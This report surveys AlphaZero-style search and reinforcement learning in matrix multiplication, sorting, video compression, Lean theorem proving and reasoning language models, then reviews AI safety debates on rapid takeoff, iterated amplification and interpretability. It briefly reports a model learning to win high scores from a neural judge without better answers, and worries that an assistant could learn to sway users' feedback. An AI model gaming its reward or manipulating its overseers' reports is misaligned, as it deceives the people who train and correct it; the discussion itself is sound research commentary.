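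AlphaTensor found a way to multiply two 4 by 4 matrices with 47 multiplications in arithmetic modulo 2, where 1 + 1 = 0. Applied repeatedly to 1,024 by 1,024 matrices, the method uses 19% fewer multiplications than Strassen's. It does not work in ordinary arithmetic, but AlphaTensor found better methods there for other sizes. For example, it reduced the number of multiplications used to multiply a 4 by 5 matrix by a 5 by 5 matrix from 80 to 76.

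AlphaDev applied the same idea to writing short sorting programs. Mankowitz, Michi and colleagues report in *Faster sorting algorithms discovered using deep reinforcement learning* (2023) that its programs sorted three numbers in 17 instructions and five numbers in 42, compared with 18 and 46 for the best human designs. For four numbers, its program only matched the length of the best human design. One saving came in a step that found the smallest of A, B and C. An earlier step had ensured that B was no larger than C, so AlphaDev's program compared only A and B.

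The routines became part of the standard C++ library of LLVM, a widely used set of programming tools. They made sorting up to 70% faster for five numbers and about 1.7% faster for more than 250,000. The adopted routine for five numbers had 43 instructions instead of 46, a saving too small to explain a 70% gain. Mankowitz and colleagues also credit code without branches, the points where a processor has to choose between two paths.

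The researchers compared AlphaDev with an older method that makes random changes to a program and tends to keep the improvements. The older method did worse than AlphaDev when it started from nothing. When it started from a good human-written program, it matched AlphaDev on lists of fixed length and used less computation. AlphaDev still did better on lists of varying length, where the shortest program is not always the fastest. Learning from scratch was therefore most useful where people had no near-optimal program to start from, or where random changes to one stopped finding improvements.

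### Video compression

A video encoder has to set how heavily to compress each frame. If it uses too many bits on a person sitting still, it has too few left for a later sports scene. In *MuZero with Self-competition for Rate Control in VP9 Video Compression*, Mandhane, Zhernov and colleagues (2022) used MuZero to choose a compression setting from 0 to 255 for each frame.

Scoring was difficult because some videos are much harder to compress than others, so a quality rating that is excellent for one clip may be poor for another. The researchers therefore compared each attempt with the program's own running average for the same video and target size. If both kept within the target, better quality earned +1 and worse quality −1. Otherwise, the one that exceeded the target by less won. As in self-play, the standard rises as the program improves, but a past average cannot respond to the program's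 choices as an opponent would.

On 3,062 five-second test clips, MuZero needed an average of 6.28% fewer bits than the video encoder's usual method for the same quality. DeepMind's *MuZero's first step from research into the real world* (2022) reports a 4% saving on part of YouTube's live traffic, where new videos that the program had never seen kept arriving. That gain is modest, but it saves a lot of data on a large service. Google DeepMind (2023) later extended the work to how the encoder groups frames and refers back to earlier ones.

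### AlphaProof: a proof checker in place of the rules

Lean is a programming language for mathematics in which a computer checks every step of a proof. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes AlphaProof, which treats Lean as the rules of a game. The state of the game lists the available facts and the goals still to prove. A move is a *tactic*, a short command that advances the proof. In a proof that there is a prime larger than any given number n, for example, one tactic defines p as the smallest prime factor of n! + 1. Lean either carries out the tactic and returns the new state, or rejects the tactic.

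Each tactic subtracts one point, so the value of a state is minus the number of steps left. When a tactic splits a goal into several subgoals that all need proofs, AlphaProof counts only the longest branch. If the subgoals need 3 and 10 steps, the value is −10, not −13. The search also favours whichever subgoal looks hardest. AlphaProof therefore judges a plan by its hardest part, much as a Go program judges a plan by its result against the opponent's best reply.

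The search uses nearly the same selection formula as AlphaZero. A tactic can be any piece of text, so the network generates a sample of tactics, and the program samples more in states that it visits often. There is no opponent, so the program never has to commit to a move and keeps extending one tree until it finds a proof or runs out of time.

AlphaProof's network, which has 3 billion weights, trained first on about 300 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of code and mathematics, and then on 300,000 steps from human proofs in Lean. Its starting point was therefore closer to the original AlphaGo's than to AlphaGo Zero's, which was random play.

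AlphaProof also needed many statements to prove, because each theorem is a new starting point, whereas every game of Go starts from the same empty board. People had written few problems in Lean, so the researchers used a version of Google's language model Gemini to translate about 1 million problems into about 80 million Lean statements, with several versions of each problem. Many translations were wrong, but AlphaProof could still try to prove or disprove the mistranslated statements.

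The main training repeated this cycle:

1. A scheduler picked a statement, preferring new ones and those that AlphaProof solved only some of the time. It asked at random for a proof or a disproof.
2. The search tried tactics in Lean until it succeeded or used up its budget. Statements that had defeated it before got a larger budget.
3. Lean checked the result, and the program discarded failed attempts.
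4. The network learned to predict the tactics in the successful proofs and disproofs, and the number of steps that remained. A tenth of each batch came from human proofs.
5. The updated network guided the next searches.

AlphaGo Zero, by contrast, learned from both wins and losses, and trained its network to match how often its search visited each move. AlphaProof's main training took about 80,000 TPU-days, and translating the problems took about another 100,000.

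For the hardest problems, AlphaProof kept training after seeing the problem. Gemini wrote hundreds of thousands of variants, such as simpler cases and possible intermediate results, and AlphaProof trained on them along with the original problem. The table shows how results improved with more computation on past non-geometry problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) and on past problems from the Putnam, a university competition.

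| Average computation per problem | IMO problems solved | Putnam problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Search, 2 TPU-minutes | 33.2% | 27.9% |
| Search, 12 TPU-hours | 43.7% | 39.4% |
| Extra training, 50 TPU-days | 53.9% | 45.5% |
| Extra training, 500 TPU-days | 58.3% | 56.1% |

AlphaProof used 360,000 times as much computation in the last row as in the first, but solved fewer than twice as many IMO problems. Even with that much computation, it solved only 20.3% of the combinatorics problems, compared with 75.7% of those in number theory.

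### The 2024 Olympiad

The IMO is a contest for the best school-age mathematicians, with six problems worth seven points each. Google DeepMind (2024) announced in July that AlphaProof and a geometry program, AlphaGeometry 2, had together solved four of that year's problems. The researchers had stopped AlphaProof's main training before the problems came out.

Experts translated the five problems outside geometry into Lean by hand. Four of these asked for an answer as well as a proof, so Gemini proposed 500 candidate answers for each. AlphaProof disproved 99% of the wrong candidates for problem 1 and 98% for problem 2, but only 7% for problem 6. After two to three days of extra training on each of these three problems, it proved the right answers. Only five human contestants had solved problem 6. AlphaProof failed on both combinatorics problems.

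Two mathematicians, Timothy Gowers and Joseph Myers, marked the proofs and gave full marks for every problem solved. The total of 28 points out of 42 matched a silver medal, one point short of gold. The comparison with human medallists is loose, because contestants get only four and a half hours for three problems. The help with translation matters less, because in a separate test the automatic translator handled all three problems that AlphaProof solved.

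Later provers also used Lean but differed in how they searched for proofs. According to *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026), Harmonic's Aristotle combines a trained proof-search model with Monte Carlo tree search and reached gold-medal level on the 2025 IMO. Seed-Prover 1.5, whose developers trained it to call tools as it works, solved 11 of the 12 Putnam problems of 2025, and two other systems, one of them AxiomProver, solved all 12. Aristotle and AxiomProver have also written Lean proofs for open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. In July 2025, language models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold level on the IMO with proofs in ordinary English, so formal proof was not essential there.

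### Programs that share only the name

AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, learned from structures that scientists had already measured. It was not built with AlphaGo's method and used no game or tree search. AlphaGeometry 2 also has a different design, in which a language model suggests extra points and lines and a rule-based program works out what follows from them.

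In 2025, AlphaEvolve, the program-rewriting system that also designed a variant of CFR+, found a way to multiply 4 by 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than Strassen's method. It beat AlphaTensor's results for complex numbers without using AlphaZero's training loop, which suggests that being able to score candidate solutions exactly matters more here than the search method.

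### Language models rewarded for correct answers

Reasoning models are language models that write out their reasoning at length before they answer. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, is the closest counterpart to AlphaGo Zero among them. In *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) started from a model that had only learned to predict text. They trained it by reinforcement learning on questions with checkable answers, skipping the usual stage of imitating worked solutions. A simple program compared the final answer with the correct one, or ran the model's code on test cases. The model earned equally weighted rewards for correct answers and for the right format, but none for reasoning in any particular way.

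For each question, the model wrote 16 answers. The training gave each answer an advantage of

A = (r − mean) / standard deviation,

where r is its reward, and the mean and standard deviation are those of the 16 rewards. Leaving format aside, suppose a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, and four of the 16 are correct. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each correct answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. The update makes the words of the correct answers more likely and those of the wrong ones less likely, much as REINFORCE did for AlphaGo's moves. A penalty also kept the model close to a reference version, which the researchers replaced every 400 steps. DeepNash used a similar device in Stratego.

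Over 10,400 training steps, the model's score on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its answers grew longer, and it increasingly checked its work and tried other approaches, although nobody had shown it how. It also mixed English and Chinese in its reasoning, so DeepSeek trained the released model, R1, partly on more readable examples.

The "Zero" in R1-Zero means less than it did in Go, because AlphaGo Zero had no human games, whereas R1-Zero's starting model had been trained on an enormous amount of human writing, including mathematics. R1-Zero also had no opponent to improve alongside it. A Go program that plays itself always faces an opponent of its own strength, but a fixed set of questions gets too easy as the model improves. If all 16 answers to a question are right, or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from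 that question.

Most training of this kind also lacks AlphaGo's tree search. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the preprint that introduced the model, describes a failed attempt to add it. The possible continuations of a text multiply far faster than moves in a board game, and when the researchers limited how many the search could try at each point, it got stuck on mediocre solutions. They also found it hard to train a value network that could judge a half-finished argument, and without a good one the search could not keep improving the model. *DeepSearch* (2025) did build tree search into training. Its model averaged 62.95% on mathematics tests, a record for models with 1.5 billion weights. Training took less than a fifth of the GPU time used by the approach it was compared with.

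The approach is also limited by its need for a reliable reward. Guo and colleagues avoided using a neural network to judge the reasoning tasks because, in long training, the model learned to get high scores without giving better answers. They expect reinforcement learning to surpass people wherever a reliable checker exists, but they have no such checker for good writing.

### Thinking longer

Noam Brown, who built Libratus and later joined OpenAI, has used his poker results to argue that language models should spend more computation on each answer. In a 2024 talk, he said that giving a poker program 20 seconds to compute during a hand helped as much as making the model 100,000 times larger and training it 100,000 times longer. He worked on OpenAI's reasoning model o1, released that year, which did better on hard problems when it had more time to compute.

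Reasoning models, like AlphaGo and Libratus, can use more computation at test time in place of more training, and AlphaProof's results show the same trade in mathematics. They are less similar in how they use that computation. Libratus solved the rest of the hand with an algorithm that approaches equilibrium. A reasoning model writes one long text, in which it may backtrack from a mistake, but nothing guarantees that it will explore the alternatives. A program can also sample many answers and take the most common one, which raised R1-Zero's AIME score from 77.9% to 86.7%. Neither method keeps a tree of positions with values and visit counts, as AlphaGo does.

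Poker also gave Brown an exact way to score each line of play. Without a way to check answers, a model may spend longer on a problem and still get it wrong.

### Self-play between language models

Some researchers have tried to restore the missing opponent. In *Absolute Zero* (2025), Andrew Zhao and colleagues had one model both write and solve programming puzzles, while a Python interpreter checked the answers. In one kind of puzzle, the solver gets a program and its input and must predict the output. The solver earns a reward for a correct answer. The puzzle-writer's reward is 1 minus the solver's success rate, or 0 if the solver never succeeds. A puzzle the solver gets right a quarter of the time earns the writer 0.75, and one it always solves earns nothing.

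This works like AlphaProof's scheduler, except that the model also invents the problems. The problems get harder as the solver improves. But the problem-writer and solver are not strictly opposed, because the writer also gains nothing when the solver always fails.

*SPIRAL* (2025), by Bo Liu and colleagues, used real zero-sum games, including tic-tac-toe and Kuhn poker. Training a small model on Kuhn poker alone improved its mathematics scores by 8.6%, without any mathematics practice. The researchers had to keep a separate average result for each seat because the first player in Kuhn poker loses slightly on average even with perfect play. With a single average, the training would have penalised that player's reasoning for a disadvantage built into the rules.

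A gain in mathematics from poker is surprising, and it isn't clear how much of it is new skill. In *Spurious Rewards* (2025), Rulin Shao and colleagues trained a model from the Qwen family, which both self-play projects also used, with random rewards. Its score on a mathematics test still rose by about 21 percentage points, compared with 29 when the rewards were correct. Models from other families gained little or nothing from random rewards. Some training may therefore bring out habits a Qwen model already had, regardless of what is rewarded.

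### Does the training add ability?

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025), Yue, Chen and colleagues tested whether reinforcement learning gives language models reasoning abilities that their base models lack. They let models try each problem k times and counted it as solved if any answer was correct, a measure called pass@k. The trained models beat their base models with one try, but the base models overtook them with tens or hundreds of tries. On one mathematics test, a base model with 32 billion weights solved about 9% more problems than its trained version at 128 tries.

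For example, suppose a base model solves problem A 30% of the time and problem B 2% of the time, and training changes these rates to 90% and 0%. With one try per problem, the average success rate rises from 16% to 45%. With 256 tries per problem, the base model almost certainly solves both, but the trained model still solves only A.

Yue and colleagues conclude that current training makes a model better at finding solutions it could already produce, but narrows the range of problems it can solve. Because a wrong argument can reach the right number by luck, they read the working on the hardest problems that the models solved. For most of these problems, the base model had produced at least one sound argument. They found the same pattern in programming, where a guess is much less likely to pass every test.

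The training method makes this result plausible. If a model solves a problem once in 10,000 tries, only about one in 600 groups of 16 answers will contain a correct one. R1-Zero saw each question fewer than twice on average, so it would usually learn nothing from such a problem. Guo and colleagues themselves write that the starting models already had substantial potential for reasoning, which good questions, a reliable checker and enough computation could unlock.

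Two replies came within weeks. In *ProRL* (2025), researchers at Nvidia trained a small model for more than 2,000 steps on a wider mix of tasks, including logic puzzles. The trained model solved some problems that its base model failed no matter how many tries it had, and it improved most where the base model had been weakest. Xumeng Wen and colleagues argued that pass@k still overrates base models because it counts correct answers reached through bad reasoning. When they required both the reasoning and the answer to be correct, the trained model stayed ahead even with many tries. But they used another language model to judge the reasoning, and its mistakes would affect the result.

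The dispute was still open in 2026. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026), published in June, disagrees with Yue and colleagues and credits a curriculum, in which the training controls which problems the model is given and when. AlphaProof is also evidence against a general limit. After its main training, it solved about 30% of past IMO problems with 300 simulations each, and Hubert and colleagues report that earlier versions could not reach that level even with far more search. AlphaProof's training was much longer than any Yue and colleagues tested, and it used problems at the edge of the program's ability.

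The results are compatible if short training on a fixed set of questions mostly sharpens existing skills, while long training on problems of rising difficulty can add new ones. Sharpening is still valuable, because a solution that turns up once in 256 tries is nearly useless unless a checker can pick it out.

### The "Era of Experience"

David Silver, who led the AlphaGo project, and Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, argue in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025) that AI has already used most of the high-quality human text, and that imitating people can't take it far beyond what people know. They expect future systems to learn mainly from their own actions, over months or years, with rewards that come from the world instead of from human ratings. A health assistant, for instance, could learn from a user's heart rate, sleep and step count. AlphaProof is one of their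 main examples, because it learned mostly from proofs it had found itself.

The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy objected in an October 2025 essay that animals don't learn from nothing, since evolution has already shaped their brains. He argued that training on human text is a practical substitute for evolution. AlphaProof and R1-Zero fit his account at least as well as Silver and Sutton's, because both started from human writing and then went well beyond imitation.

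The proposed rewards are a bigger problem. Lean accepts only valid proofs, but a user's step count can rise without their health improving. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argues that Silver and Sutton have no workable plan for rewards that would make such systems care about people's interests. Silver and Sutton suggest that users' feedback could correct a badly chosen reward over time, but that relies on people noticing the flaw and on the system not learning to influence what they report.

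Practice is also far slower outside a simulator. AlphaProof could attempt millions of statements, and a failed proof harmed nobody. The effects of a health assistant's advice might take months to appear, and the assistant cannot give the same person different advice over the same months to compare the results.

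## What have AI safety researchers concluded from these results?

AlphaGo Zero restarted an old argument about how quickly AI might outgrow human control. Its training loop also inspired a proposal for building powerful AI that does what people want. Its successor, AlphaZero, let researchers test whether experts can learn from a program that plays better than they do.

### Yudkowsky and Hanson on rapid takeoff

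In 2008 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, debated the economist Robin Hanson about whether one AI system could suddenly overtake the rest of the world, an event they called "foom". Yudkowsky thought it could, mainly because an AI able to improve its own design would get better at improving it. Hanson expected AI's abilities to come from accumulated knowledge and from specialised parts built by many companies, so that no single project could get far ahead.

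In *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, Yudkowsky (2017) argued that AlphaGo Zero was evidence for his side of the debate. The program discarded centuries of human Go knowledge and played better without it. One laboratory built it to a simple design, without relying on a market of AI firms for the parts. He also noted that in about two years Go programs went from never beating a professional to far surpassing all of them, without the self-improvement he had expected to drive such gains.

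Yudkowsky accepted that AlphaGo was not a general AI, and that Go is a closed system in which a program can practise against itself. But he noted that people had the same rules and still took centuries to learn the game. He argued that anyone who expected the wider world to slow AI down now had to assume that facts about the world would be very hard to learn, even for a system that learns this fast.

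Hanson replied that computer science already had many simple, general tools that beat people at particular tasks, such as sorting a list or fitting a line to data, and that AlphaGo Zero was one more. Most software still solves problems by combining many tools in complicated ways, so he thought a new tool for a narrow task was weak evidence about systems as broad as the world economy. AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* lists what could change his mind, including single innovations that greatly improve a system's performance. AlphaGo Zero was arguably such an innovation, but only for Go.

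Later events support parts of both views. Others soon built Go programs comparable to DeepMind's, such as KataGo. This fits Hanson's expectation that knowledge spreads. But AlphaZero's method worked for chess and shogi with almost no changes, which supports Yudkowsky's side. In a later comment on Yudkowsky's post, Daniel Kokotajlo wrote that much the same could be said of the language models GPT-2 and GPT-3, whose simple design and heavy use of computing power beat many specialised programs. However, those models learned from a vast amount of human writing, the kind of accumulated knowledge Hanson had emphasised.

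Yudkowsky later wrote that AI had needed even less complexity than he expected. He also concluded that if more computing power is enough to produce capable systems, AI might spend some time at interesting levels short of superintelligence. That possibility makes a sudden takeoff less certain.

### Did AlphaGo break the trend?

AlphaGo surprised some experts more than others. Rémi Coulom, who wrote Crazy Stone, suggested in 2014 that beating the best players might take another ten years. Michael Bowling, whose team solved limit hold'em, said in early 2015 that it would take five years at most. In 2011, Hiroshi Yamashita, another Go programmer, had extrapolated from past results and predicted 2015, which was a year too early. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the estimated chance that a program would beat a professional rose from 30% before the Fan Hui result to 90% after it. Nobody had surveyed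 experts systematically, so the common claim that AlphaGo came a decade early is based on a few people's remarks.

In a passage quoted in *AlphaGo as evidence of discontinuous takeoff*, Yudkowsky argued that AlphaGo contained little innovation compared with earlier AI, "and yet it broke trends on Go performance". However, roughly three-quarters of AlphaGo's lead over Crazy Stone in DeepMind's 2016 tournament came from extra hardware and time. AlphaGo was about 960 Elo points ahead with eight GPUs and five seconds a move, and about 250 ahead with one GPU and two seconds a move. It still needed its new design to turn the extra hardware and time into better play.

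DeepMind also had more people working on the problem, with 15 to 20 on AlphaGo compared with one or two on Facebook's program. Neural networks were already improving rival programs. Facebook's had gained two or three amateur ranks within months, and a version of Zen briefly reached 7 dan on the KGS Go server in January 2016. The later AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero used unusually large amounts of computation in training, and the long-term trend in training computation fits other record-setting models much better when these two are excluded.

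AlphaGo was well ahead of the trend in Go programs' strength over time, but not clearly ahead of what one would expect given its hardware and staff. The surprise was partly that a large company had decided to spend so much on Go.

How fast the progress looks also depends on where one starts counting. Grace (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, estimates that Go programs took more than 30 years to go from beginner to superhuman play, with most of the dramatic progress in the last two. Chess had no comparable jump. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* found that between 1984 and 2018 the best program's rating never rose at once by more than ten years' worth of normal progress. Progress in one game is therefore a poor guide to how abruptly AI will improve at another task.

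### AlphaGo Zero's loop as a model for alignment

Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue what people want. Reinforcement learning makes this difficult because nobody knows how to write a reward that captures everything people care about. In *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification* (2017), Paul Christiano, then a researcher at OpenAI, suggested that an AI might avoid this problem by learning to copy a slower, more careful version of its own thinking, much as AlphaGo Zero's policy learns by copying the decisions of its own search.

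He called the method iterated amplification. Suppose someone asks a model whether a city should build a bridge. The slow process splits the question into smaller ones about cost, traffic and alternatives, has the model answer each one, and combines the answers. Training then teaches the model to give the combined answer directly.

| Step | AlphaGo Zero | Iterated amplification |
|---|---|---|
| Quick judgement | The network's probabilities for each move | The model's immediate answer |
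| Slower, better judgement | A search that uses the network 1,600 times | A process that uses the model many times on parts of the question |
| Training | The network learns to predict the search's choice | The model learns to predict the combined answer |
| Next round | A better network makes the search stronger | A better model can handle harder questions |
| Outside check | The result of the finished game | No exact equivalent |

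The method works only if the slow process makes the model more capable without changing its goals. Christiano accepted that tree search would not meet this condition if it pursued a simple goal in the real world. He hoped that a system that already wanted to be aligned could become both smarter and better aligned by thinking for longer.

A LessWrong user called fig noticed that Christiano's description of the search includes rollouts, which AlphaGo Zero had dropped. The analogy still holds without rollouts, but the exact score then comes in through the results of training games. If AlphaGo Zero's network starts to favour moves that merely look good, it loses games, and those results correct it.

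Human values provide no final score like the one in a game of Go. Suppose each round of amplification has a 1% chance of introducing a distortion that nobody notices or later corrects. After 50 rounds, the chance of at least one distortion is 1 − 0.99^50, or about 39%. Christiano agreed in the comments that AlphaGo Zero was "better-grounded" than iterated amplification in general.

Yudkowsky made a similar objection in 2018, arguing that AlphaGo Zero keeps trying to win because Go has exact scoring. He also doubted that combining well-meaning parts would produce a well-meaning whole. If thousands of people each do a small piece of a calculation that none of them understands, he argued, they cannot steer the result through good intentions. Christiano replied that he was not assuming they could. He argued that systems go wrong when some part of the process optimises for the wrong thing, so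 he wanted to start with weak systems that don't do this and combine them without introducing the problem. He agreed that detecting harmful side effects and preventing rare failures were hard problems in themselves.

*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) tested the method on algorithmic problems and found that a model could learn without an outside reward. This shows that the method can work when the steps for combining answers are sound. The paper did not test it on questions about human values, which are harder because they have no definite right answers.

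The strict form of safe subgame solving in poker is closer to the kind of step Christiano needed, because it changes a strategy in a way that is guaranteed not to make it worse. The guarantee is possible because poker's rules define what a hand can earn. Nobody can prove that amplification preserves what people want without a similar definition of what that is. Even with an exact score, a program can still have blind spots, as the ring attack on KataGo showed.

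### Human concepts inside AlphaZero

If AI systems become better than people at important work, their users will need a way to understand or check what they do. AlphaZero is a useful test case because it learned chess without studying human games.

McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, looked for human chess concepts in AlphaZero's network. They used probes, which are simple formulas fitted to predict a concept from the network's internal numbers. The concepts included parts of the evaluation formula of the chess program Stockfish and 116 others, such as whether a player could be checkmated on the next move. They fitted the probes on up to 100,000 positions from human games, tested them on 30,000 others, and repeated this for each layer and many stages of training.

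The probes found little at first, but after about 32,000 of the million training steps they could predict many of the concepts well. By 128,000 steps, the value AlphaZero placed on each piece was close to the one chess players use. Before he saw these results, Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion, judged games between versions from different stages of training. He thought AlphaZero first learned what the pieces were worth and then how to keep the king safe, which agreed with the measurements.

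A successful probe shows that the network contains information about a concept, but not that the network uses it to choose a move. Most probes stopped improving about halfway through the network, and the researchers could not explain most of the patterns they found in its later layers. People could therefore recognise some of what AlphaZero had learned but not follow how it reached a decision.

### Teaching four grandmasters

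Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked in AlphaZero for ideas that people did not already have. They compared the line of play that AlphaZero's search selected with worse lines from the same search. For each comparison, they tried to find a small set of internal features that distinguished the better line from the worse ones at every step, and treated this set as a possible concept.

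The researchers then tried to teach each concept to an earlier version of AlphaZero, training it on some example positions and testing it on others. This stage eliminated 97.6% of the concepts. They also compared AlphaZero's games with human games and removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts because these already seemed to be present in human play.

Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, tried to solve puzzles based on the remaining concepts. They then studied AlphaZero's solutions and tried new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

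| Grandmaster | Correct before studying | Correct after studying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from solving 25% of the puzzles to 47%. Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. That error looks too small, because with two falls and three ties the ordinary standard error would be at least 0.32. The gain would probably still be more than luck, but the evidence is weaker than reported.

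No comparison group tried the second set of puzzles without studying AlphaZero's solutions. The grandmasters may have learned the particular concepts, or they may just have learned to look for strange moves. Schut and colleagues mention this possibility and call the study a proof of concept.

In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop to a sensible central square. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke a pawn move, then retreated it to the same square. The pawn move weakened the opponent's king, which made a queen sacrifice worthwhile several moves later. The grandmasters could appreciate such plans after seeing them, but nobody could state exactly what the puzzles for one concept had in common.

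### What Go professionals learned

Shin and colleagues (2023) used a strong program to score more than 5.8 million moves by professional Go players from 1950 to 2021, comparing the chance of winning after each human move with the chance after the program's choice. They found that professionals made better moves after superhuman programs appeared. New moves also became more common and were more often good.

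*Computers and chess masters*, a review of research on AI and elite players, describes another study, in which Choi and colleagues found that move quality was fairly stable until a strong free program came out in 2017, then rose by more than half a percentage point within a year and by about two points within two. Younger players gained much more than older ones. Korean players who had no access to such programs during their army service did not improve significantly, while their peers did. Both groups knew about AlphaGo's victories, so this is good evidence that the programs caused the improvement.

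Karlsson, an essayist, notes that human play began to improve 18 months after the Lee Sedol match, around the release of the free program Leela Zero. Players apparently needed a program they could consult, not just proof that better play was possible. He also writes that the weakest professionals soon became better than the strongest had been before AI, but the research he relied on measured average move quality and did not compare those two groups.

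These scores can't fully distinguish understanding from imitation. A player who memorises the openings a program plays most often will score well when a similar program rates the moves. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* reports that human moves have matched such a program's choices much more often since 2017. The increase in good new moves suggests that players also developed their own ideas, but it doesn't show how well they understood why the program chose its moves.

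Lee Sedol thinks AI has widened the skill gap between professionals because the best players make better use of it, a view he gave in a July 2026 lecture covered in Seoul Shinmun's *‘알파고 대국’ 10주년 맞은 이세돌* (2026). That September, 파이낸셜뉴스's *알파고 이후 AI 고도화* (2026) reported him saying that a player who understands about three in ten of a program's moves can be among the very best, and that he would now need a head start against Shin Jin-seo. These are an expert's impressions, not measurements. They are compatible with the finding about younger players, but that study compared ages, not ranks. If Lee is right, even leading professionals cannot explain most of the moves they learn from.

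Players may still find a stronger program's mistakes without understanding most of its play. Kellin Pelrine beat KataGo by using a weakness that another program had found and that he could understand. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* (2025) concludes that people will lose every match, based on AlphaGo Zero's rating of more than 1,200 points above any human's, but that rating came from games between programs.
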